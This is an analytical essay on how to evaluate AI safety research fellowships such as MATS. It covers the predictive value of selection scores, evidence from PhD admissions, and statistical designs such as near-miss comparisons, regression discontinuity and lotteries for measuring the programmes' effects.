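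Something like this may have happened at MATS. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for commitment to the mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Selection could explain this if weaker programmers got in by showing unusual commitment, since there is no obvious reason why good programmers in general would care less about AI safety. The correlations between coding scores and research execution were all close to zero.

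The application score that MATS used in summer 2026 also became less informative after MATS had used it to narrow the pool. A language model graded applicants' materials, and the score for the empirical track was weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the score's AUC for predicting whether a mentor would rank an applicant was 0.82 in the whole pool but 0.68 among those who had reached the mentors. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave some of these applicants a five-hour engineering test of their own. Among the 87 who completed it, all of whom had already passed several rounds of selection, the application score had a correlation of only 0.05 with the test result (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26), according to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*

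The analysis recommends dropping the CodeSignal test or giving it less weight. The data support not using the test to choose between strong applicants, but too few weak programmers were admitted and rated to show whether it is useful for screening them out. MATS has continued to test coding, and its winter 2027 application included a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for the empirical track.

To find out whether a score predicts who will do well, a programme needs to know how some low-scoring people would have done. In summer 2026, MATS sent a few applicants to mentors by special routes. Fourteen got through because of excellent coding scores, and mentors ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of everyone at that stage. But MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* shows that these 14 had slightly better application scores on average than the others at that stage, so they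 may not have been low scorers.

Another 14 who had not passed the usual screen were trainees of Neel Nanda, a mentor with a separate selection process. Eight of them were on a mentor's list, though Nanda may have ranked some of them himself. So mentors do want some people whom the score would have rejected. The analysis can't show whether those people turn out to be good researchers, because it came too early to have ratings for this cohort.

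A Yale student group in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has tried a simpler solution. According to *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, the group had found no evidence after two years that its interview rankings predicted engagement. One autumn it admitted everyone it had interviewed, which would let it see how engaged the lowest-ranked people became. A research fellowship could not afford to admit every applicant, but it could set aside a few places for people it ranked low.

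### How well do senior researchers spot talent?

Experienced researchers may notice qualities that an application form misses, but they are often wrong about people they have met once. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) describes one attempt to check this. An anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who were already interested in AI safety. The researcher rated from memory, on a ten-point scale, how promising each had first seemed, then looked up what each had done since and rated them again.

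The ratings rose by only 0.05 points on average, so the researcher had not been too optimistic or pessimistic overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, which is large given that most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who looked most promising at the end had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

How well the first impressions predicted the later ratings depends on how much the ratings varied between people, which the post does not report. If the spread was the same both times, then

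correlation = 1 − (standard deviation of the changes)² ÷ (2 × (standard deviation of the ratings)²)

If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the correlation would be about 0.35, and if they had one of 1.5 points, it would be about 0.58. First impressions could therefore have been a weak predictor or a fairly good one.

The researcher also guessed the first ratings years later, already knowing how some of these people had turned out. That probably made the early impressions look more accurate than they were. But people change, so a rating that was fair at the time can turn out wrong. The ratings are one person's judgements, and the researcher did not take them too seriously.

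LawrenceC's post adds several stories of early rejection. An organiser of a 2015 workshop told LawrenceC that they were probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, and OpenAI later rejected them twice for internships. LawrenceC went on to do alignment research at several organisations. Such stories show that people can succeed after being rejected, but they come only from people who succeeded, so they cannot show how often selectors are wrong.

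An applicant's chances also depend on who reads the application, since different selectors can reach different conclusions about the same person. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who did poorly on a coding test and was unsuccessful with eight of the nine groups of mentors they applied to in 2026. The ninth, OpenAI's safety team, accepted them after an interview about a paper and their research ideas, although OpenAI had turned them down for its own fellowship. This need not mean that anyone made a mistake, since mentors want different skills.

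### Lessons from PhD admissions

American doctoral programmes in biomedicine have studied the same problem with more students and clearer outcomes. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, looked at 280 students who started at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. They compared each student's application with the number of first-author papers the student later published.

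Grades, months of research experience, scores on the GRE (a standardised test for graduate admissions) and ratings from about five half-hour interviews with faculty did not differ significantly between the most and least productive students, but the ratings that came with recommendation letters did. Students with the best recommendation ratings went on to average 1.92 first-author papers, compared with about 1.14 for those whose average rating was "outstanding" (the second-highest of five ratings) or lower. The difference is useful, though there was a lot of overlap. Students with no papers had also received slightly better ratings than those who were only ever middle authors.

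*The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) reported similar results for 495 students at Vanderbilt University. GRE scores predicted first-semester grades, but not who would finish the PhD, publish more or win a fellowship. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 4,600 people who trained as both doctors and researchers. Grades and medical admission test scores did not predict their performance in training or their later research effort, even in comparisons of the top and bottom fifths.

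All three studies cover only people who got in, whose scores probably vary less than those of all applicants, and this could hide a real relationship. The Vanderbilt students scored about 100 points above the national average on each of two main parts of the GRE. Bridgeman and Cline (2022), in *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?*, examined chemistry students at two selective universities. In the quarter with the lowest scores on the mathematical part, 30% dropped out, compared with 14% in the highest quarter, a statistically significant difference. The correlation between scores and dropping out was only −0.18, so a correlation that looks negligible can still matter to an admissions committee. Bridgeman worked for the company that runs the GRE, and Cline had retired from it.

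Researchers sometimes adjust for restriction of range with a formula, in which r is the correlation among admitted students and u is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of admitted students' scores:

corrected correlation = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If r is 0.2 and applicants' scores vary twice as much as those of the people selected, the corrected figure is about 0.38. *Predictive validities* (2009) argues that such corrections can make a test look better for actual decisions than it is. The formula also assumes that the programme selected people on the test alone. A correlation near zero, such as the one for MATS's coding test, would stay near zero after correction, even if it was low because the weaker coders who were selected had other strengths.

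A better check is to admit people without looking at their test scores. One Vanderbilt programme did this with 32 students whose GRE scores ran from the 1st to the 91st percentile, and 28 of them earned a PhD. This is good evidence that people with low scores can succeed if a programme selects and supports them well. The data do not rule out a relationship between scores and later results, although Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019) claim in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* that they rule out even a mild one. A mathematical score 20 percentile points higher was associated with 15% more papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% fewer to 39% more. At the top of that interval, a student who scored 60 points higher would be expected to publish 2.7 times as many papers.

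The finding about recommendation letters is probably the most useful for alignment programmes, because the people who wrote them had usually watched the applicant do research for months. Employers in the field also rely heavily on such recommendations. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that, in one cohort, fellows with a reference from an AI safety organisation had an average mentor rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others. But once reviewers' scores were taken into account, knowing about such a reference did not help predict the ratings. The analysis covered only where referees worked, not how highly they rated the applicant.

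Referees can be biased, and relying on references from people already in the field favours applicants who know them. A part-time supervised project, such as those SPAR runs, could let newcomers earn an informed reference. SPAR's mentors could rate each participant on a standard form, and fellowships could later check whether those ratings predicted good research better than their own tests did.

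## What study would show whether alignment programmes work, and is it worth running?

The evaluation specialist who audited 17 alignment programmes in 2026 also proposed a study that could supply the comparison group they lack. These programmes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep the records, so an evaluator could compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed, as Jacob and Lefgren did for US National Institutes of Health fellowships. No programme would have to change how it selects or teaches people, and a first study could start with past applicants.

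### The near-miss proposal

The study would have five steps:

1. The evaluator decides what counts as success and publishes the definitions and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data. The main measure would be whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and a second would be whether they have published.
2. The programme supplies its stored application scores, and the evaluator lists the people just above and just below the admission line.
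3. Researchers look up both groups on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings.
4. Someone who does not know who got in decides which people meet the definition of success.
5. The evaluator compares the two groups and publishes the result, whatever it is.

Publishing the plan first matters because a programme could otherwise run the comparison privately and release it only if the results were good. Success is also hard to define at 18 months because most MATS fellows stay on for an extension. Counting the extension as working in the field would give MATS credit for paying its own alumni, but excluding it would leave a fellow with a 12-month extension very little time to find a job by the 18-month mark. Looking everyone up again after three years would solve this.

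Public profiles should be good enough for the third step. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* missed people who leave a fellowship off their profile, but an evaluator with a list of applicants could avoid this by searching for everyone by name. Before the fourth step, a colleague would have to remove names and any mention of the programme from the records.

A study of alignment programmes should follow all the near-misses, including those who gave up. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes how a study of science funding could have been misled by looking only at people who reapplied. Researchers who missed a grant and later reapplied had a higher citation impact than those who had won the first time. The study team thought this was probably because rejected people were more likely to reapply if their research had gone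 well since.

Consent is a more awkward problem. ML4Good, for example, asks applicants to let it store their data to process and evaluate their applications, which does not obviously cover a study of their careers. A programme could ask past applicants for fresh consent, but those who had done well might be more likely to agree, which would give the study the same bias as an alumni survey. The programme could instead write an assessment of why the study is a legitimate use of the data, replace names with codes, and report no results for individuals. For future applicants, it could add a consent tick-box to the application form.

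### How many people would it take?

Suppose half of the near-misses end up working in the field. If the two groups are the same size, the smallest difference that a simple comparison would reliably detect is roughly

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of people in each group)

"Reliably" means that if the true difference were this large, the study would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. The 2.8 is the sum of two standard values, 1.960 and 0.842. *Statistical primer* gives both values and a fuller version of the formula.

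| People in each group | About the size of | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | One ARENA course | 36 percentage points |
| 120 | One MATS cohort | 18 points |
| 480 | Four MATS cohorts | 9 points |

(The fuller formula gives about 33 points for the smallest groups and almost the same answers for the others.)

A study of one ARENA course would therefore be nearly useless unless the course had an enormous effect. An evaluator who compared a MATS cohort with an equal number of narrowly rejected applicants would probably detect a gap like the 25 points between Stanford's Biodesign fellows and its rejected finalists. They would miss a 16-point gap, like the one at UCLA's summer programme in bioinformatics, about three times in ten.

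A statistically insignificant result would not show that a programme had failed. If 58% of fellows and 50% of near-misses were working in the field, with 120 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to 21 percentage points. A funder could still use the top of that range to estimate a minimum cost per person added to the field. MATS spent $27,000 per fellow on stipends and computing in summer 2026, so even with a 21-point increase it would have paid almost $130,000 for each person added, before housing and staff.

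These calculations assume that the people just above the line are no better than those just below it. A regression discontinuity design drops that assumption by adjusting for the score, but it needs more people:

number of people needed, relative to a randomised trial = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between an applicant's score and whether they got in. The more closely admission follows the score, the harder it is to separate their effects. *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, gives the multiple as 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve with the cut-off in the middle, and 4 if they are evenly spread.

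The multiple is smaller for a programme that admits few people. If scores follow a bell curve and only the top tenth get in, a regression discontinuity design needs about 1.5 times as many applicants as a randomised trial, according to IES's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a report for the US Department of Education. But this assumes that outcomes rise in a straight line with the score across the whole pool, which is unlikely when some applicants have barely heard of alignment and others have published on it. Evaluators usually deal with this by discarding people far from the cut-off, which leaves much less data. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* (Deke and Dragoset, 2012) used data from four education studies and found that the design needed 9 to 17 times as many schools or students as a randomised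 trial.

To detect an 18-point difference, an evaluator would thus need 330 to 480 people on each side if the multiple is 2.75 to 4, and about 1,100 to 2,000 if it is one of the larger ones. Researchers often ignore this problem. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) examined 64 analyses in political science and found that only 22% had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about 10 percentage points when the base rate is 50%.

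No alignment programme is large enough to run such a study alone in a single year, so the proposal is to pool several programmes. One year's fellows might be enough if most programmes took part. Applicants' scores are not comparable across programmes, and even members of one selection panel can mean different things by the same score, so the evaluator would have to compare applicants within each programme's application round and then average the results. That would show whether fellowships work in general, but probably not which ones work best.

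### Using the MATS waiting list

MATS is the obvious place to start because it is large and keeps detailed records, but its selection process has no single cut-off that would suit a regression discontinuity design. In summer 2026 it used a numerical score to decide which applicants would reach the mentors, and it found that mentors almost never ranked those who only just got through. Reaching the passing score therefore hardly changed an applicant's chance of becoming a fellow, so comparing applicants just above and just below it would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship's effect.

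The main decisions came later, when each mentor or team ranked its own applicants. *Breaking Ties* (2021) develops a method for admission systems with many separate rankings. It calculates each applicant's chance of a place from where they applied and how close they came to each cut-off, then compares people who had the same chance. The method is designed for large systems, but MATS has almost as many mentors as fellows, so a typical list has only one or two people on either side of the cut-off.

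A simpler option is to compare the 126 people who received an offer in summer 2026 with the 63 on the waiting list, since mentors ranked everyone in both groups. With groups of this size, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more.

The two groups are not quite alike, because offers went to the people mentors ranked highest. The group with offers also has a larger share of empirical applicants. According to MATS, 107 of the 147 ranked applicants in the empirical track got an offer (73%), compared with 36 of the 75 in theory (48%), though some people applied to both. If empirical researchers find jobs more easily, comparing the whole groups would make MATS look more effective than it is. The evaluator should therefore compare people within the same track, and within the same mentor's list where possible.

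Some of the near-misses will also become fellows later, either by reapplying or by joining a different fellowship. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Returning applicants made up 86 of the 188 ranked people whose history was known. As in the mentoring trial for women in economics, the evaluator should keep everyone in the group that the first decision put them in and scale up the difference to correct for these later fellowships. If everyone offered a place accepts it and 30% of the waiting list later do a similar fellowship, a true effect of 10 points will appear as 7 before the correction.

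The 18-month results for this group will not be available until about autumn 2027. Evaluators could study earlier cohorts now, but until 2026 each mentor or team handled its own applications, so they would have to work out from each one's records which applicants narrowly missed a place.

### The case against measuring

Ryan Kidd of MATS has made the most detailed case against such studies. His first argument is that they could miss how much a programme speeds up people's entry into the field, which is MATS's main aim. A fellow who would have found a job in the field after two years but finds one after six months contributes an extra 18 months of work. A study that checked only where people were working after three years would show no effect.

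That is a good reason to record when people got their first job, which is usually on their public profile. The evaluator could count the months each person had worked in the field, leaving out the fellowship and any extension. If those totals had a standard deviation of six months, a comparison of 120 fellows with 120 near-misses would reliably detect a difference of about two months:

2.8 × 6 × √(2 ÷ 120) ≈ 2.2

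Kidd's second argument is that a study that made selection worse could do real damage before its results were known. He expects very powerful AI within a few years, so every cohort matters, and the most important results of a fellowship, such as new organisations and senior appointments, typically take another 6 to 18 months to appear. MATS mentors are unpaid and choose whom they work with, and the best of them want only the best applicants. If MATS assigned them people they had not chosen, some might leave. Kidd thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, so the field could not easily replace the supervision it lost.

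This is a strong argument against allocating all the places by lottery, but a retrospective study would not affect any mentor or delay any cohort. If two people each spent half an hour looking up and coding each of 250 former applicants, the work would take 250 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $25,000, slightly less than the stipend and computing budget for one MATS fellow. If powerful AI does arrive within a few years, funders also have less time to correct a mistake about which programmes to expand.

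Kidd also thinks that Coefficient Giving's unpublished evaluations of MATS may be better than anything an outside evaluator could produce. Judging alignment research takes specialist knowledge, and people who have it are hard to hire. Counting jobs can also mislead, because a programme could place many people in work that turns out to be harmful. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether RLHF, a standard method of training models with human ratings, has been good or bad for safety.

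An evaluator with no background in alignment could not judge what a fellow's research is worth. But even an expert would need a comparison group to tell whether the fellow would have done the research anyway. Funders also mainly want to know which of the available grants is best, rather than how much a programme changes. Kidd supports having an independent evaluator for AI safety, and says he would fund one if it were not a conflict of interest.

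He also asks what anyone would do with the answer. It might show whether fellowships are a better use of money than academic grants, but only if someone had studied the grants equally carefully. The programmes themselves could use it more immediately. They could act on a finding that, for example, fellows find jobs sooner but not better ones, or that fewer of them end up making AI more capable.

### The best participants

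A near-miss study does not test the people who may matter most. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and similar programmes said a course of 15 people is mostly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Organisers include the others partly because they can't tell in advance who the three will be. If a course brought its three best people into the field a year sooner and did nothing for anyone else, the study would probably find no effect, because none of the three is likely to have been near the admission line.

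The specialist who proposed the study replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may make the least difference to them. That is plausible for whether they get a job, but less convincing for the quality of their research, since a very able person might gain more than others from a good supervisor. Nobody has data on this for alignment.

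A near-miss study is most useful for deciding how large a programme should be. A funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60 needs to know how the programme affects applicants near the admissions cutoff, since they would fill the extra places. The same result would be a poor guide to whether the programme should exist.

Programmes have different admission standards, so pooling their data could provide some information about stronger applicants. *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) proposes a method for doing this and applies it to a student aid scheme with more than one cut-off. Suppose that one fellowship admits people who score at least 70 and another requires 80. Applicants who score 75 get into the first but not the second, so an evaluator can compare the two groups to estimate the first fellowship's effect on people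 well above its cut-off. The groups may differ in other ways, so the method measures the gap in their outcomes below 70, where nobody gets in, and assumes that the gap would be the same at 75 if nobody were admitted. The fellowships would need to score people on the same scale, which they don't currently do. Even then, the method could not estimate effects for people who score high enough to get into every programme.

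### Asking employers who else they would have hired

If fellows take jobs that near-misses would otherwise have had, a near-miss study will exaggerate a programme's effect on the field. Imagine 100 fellows and 100 near-misses competing for 100 jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would get 50. With it, the fellows get 60 and the near-misses 40. The study would show a 20-percentage-point effect, although the field would still have 100 people in these jobs.

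Crépon and colleagues measured displacement by comparing local labour markets in France. The alignment field is too small for that, and people all over the world apply for the same jobs. The only practical alternative is to ask employers who else they could have hired.

When an organisation hires a former fellow, the hiring manager could fill in a very short survey. They would name the other finalists and say whether, if the fellow had not applied, they would have hired someone equally good, hired someone weaker, kept looking or dropped the post. Managers probably like to think they chose by far the best candidate, so it would help if they rated the finalists before making an offer. It would also help to check later whether the runners-up found other jobs in the field. If a runner-up did, the field has not lost them, though it may have lost another good candidate who would otherwise have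 got that job.

Researchers could then use the answers to adjust the estimate from a near-miss study. An 18-point effect on 120 fellows amounts to about 22 people. That would fall to about 11 if half of them took jobs that employers would otherwise have given to equally good candidates, who then left the field.

The share could be much lower than half, because some alignment organisations may create a post only when they meet the right person, and such a hire displaces nobody. Employers could also estimate what it would have cost them to find the same person without the fellowship. That estimate would put a value on certification, which an evaluator who looks only at fellows' careers will miss.

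Employers also have records of how long posts stay open, how often they readvertise them and how many people apply for each. These would be better evidence of what kind of people the field lacks than the interviews available so far.

### What a lottery would add

Even a careful near-miss study leaves some doubt, because mentors may have ranked some people higher for strengths the study doesn't measure. A lottery would remove that doubt, and it need not cover everyone. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) analyses a compromise in which the strongest applicants get a place, the weakest do not, and chance decides among those in the middle. The paper cites an evaluation of student aid in Nebraska that worked this way.

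Owen and Varian calculate how much a lottery adds to a regression discontinuity design when half of all applicants get in and scores are evenly spread:

gain in efficiency = 1 + 3Δ² × (2 − Δ²)

A study that assigns half of applicants by lottery is as informative as a regression discontinuity design with 2.3 times as many people, and one that assigns everyone by lottery is as informative as a design with four times as many. For programmes that admit few people, one option is to limit the lottery to the second-best tenth of applicants. The variance of the estimated effect is then about 60% of what it would be in a regression discontinuity design of the same size.

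MATS could run a lottery that respects mentors' choices. A mentor with two places might take their first choice outright and let MATS draw lots for the second place between two people they would be equally happy to supervise. Application scores are little better than chance at separating such closely matched candidates, and if mentors' judgement is no better, they would lose very little by accepting the draw. In principle, the 189 people ranked in summer 2026 would have been enough to fill 63 places outright and draw lots among the other 126 for the remaining 63. A study with one such cohort would reliably detect a difference of about 25 points, compared with 14 points for three cohorts and 10 for six.

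Programmes often put people on a waiting list in random order and make offers until every place is taken. Researchers then compare people who got an offer with people who did not, but de Chaisemartin and Behaghel (2015) show in *Estimating the effect of treatments allocated by randomized waiting lists* that these groups are not comparable. Offers stop when someone takes the last place, so the last person to get an offer is always someone who accepted. Suppose that half of the people on a long list would accept and there is only one place. On average, 69% of those who get an offer would accept, compared with 50% of the whole list. The problem is worst on short lists, which most mentors have. De Chaisemartin and Behaghel offer a corrected estimate, but a programme could avoid the problem by fixing the number of offers before the draw.

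Programmes should explain the lottery before people apply. They could also give applicants who lose it a letter for employers confirming that mentors had judged them good enough for a place.

MATS could give the letter to a randomly chosen half of the losers. An evaluator could then compare losers with and without a letter to see how much certification helps people get jobs. Comparing the winners with the losers who had a letter would show what the mentor, the colleagues and three months of research add. The groups would be smaller, so the study would need several cohorts.
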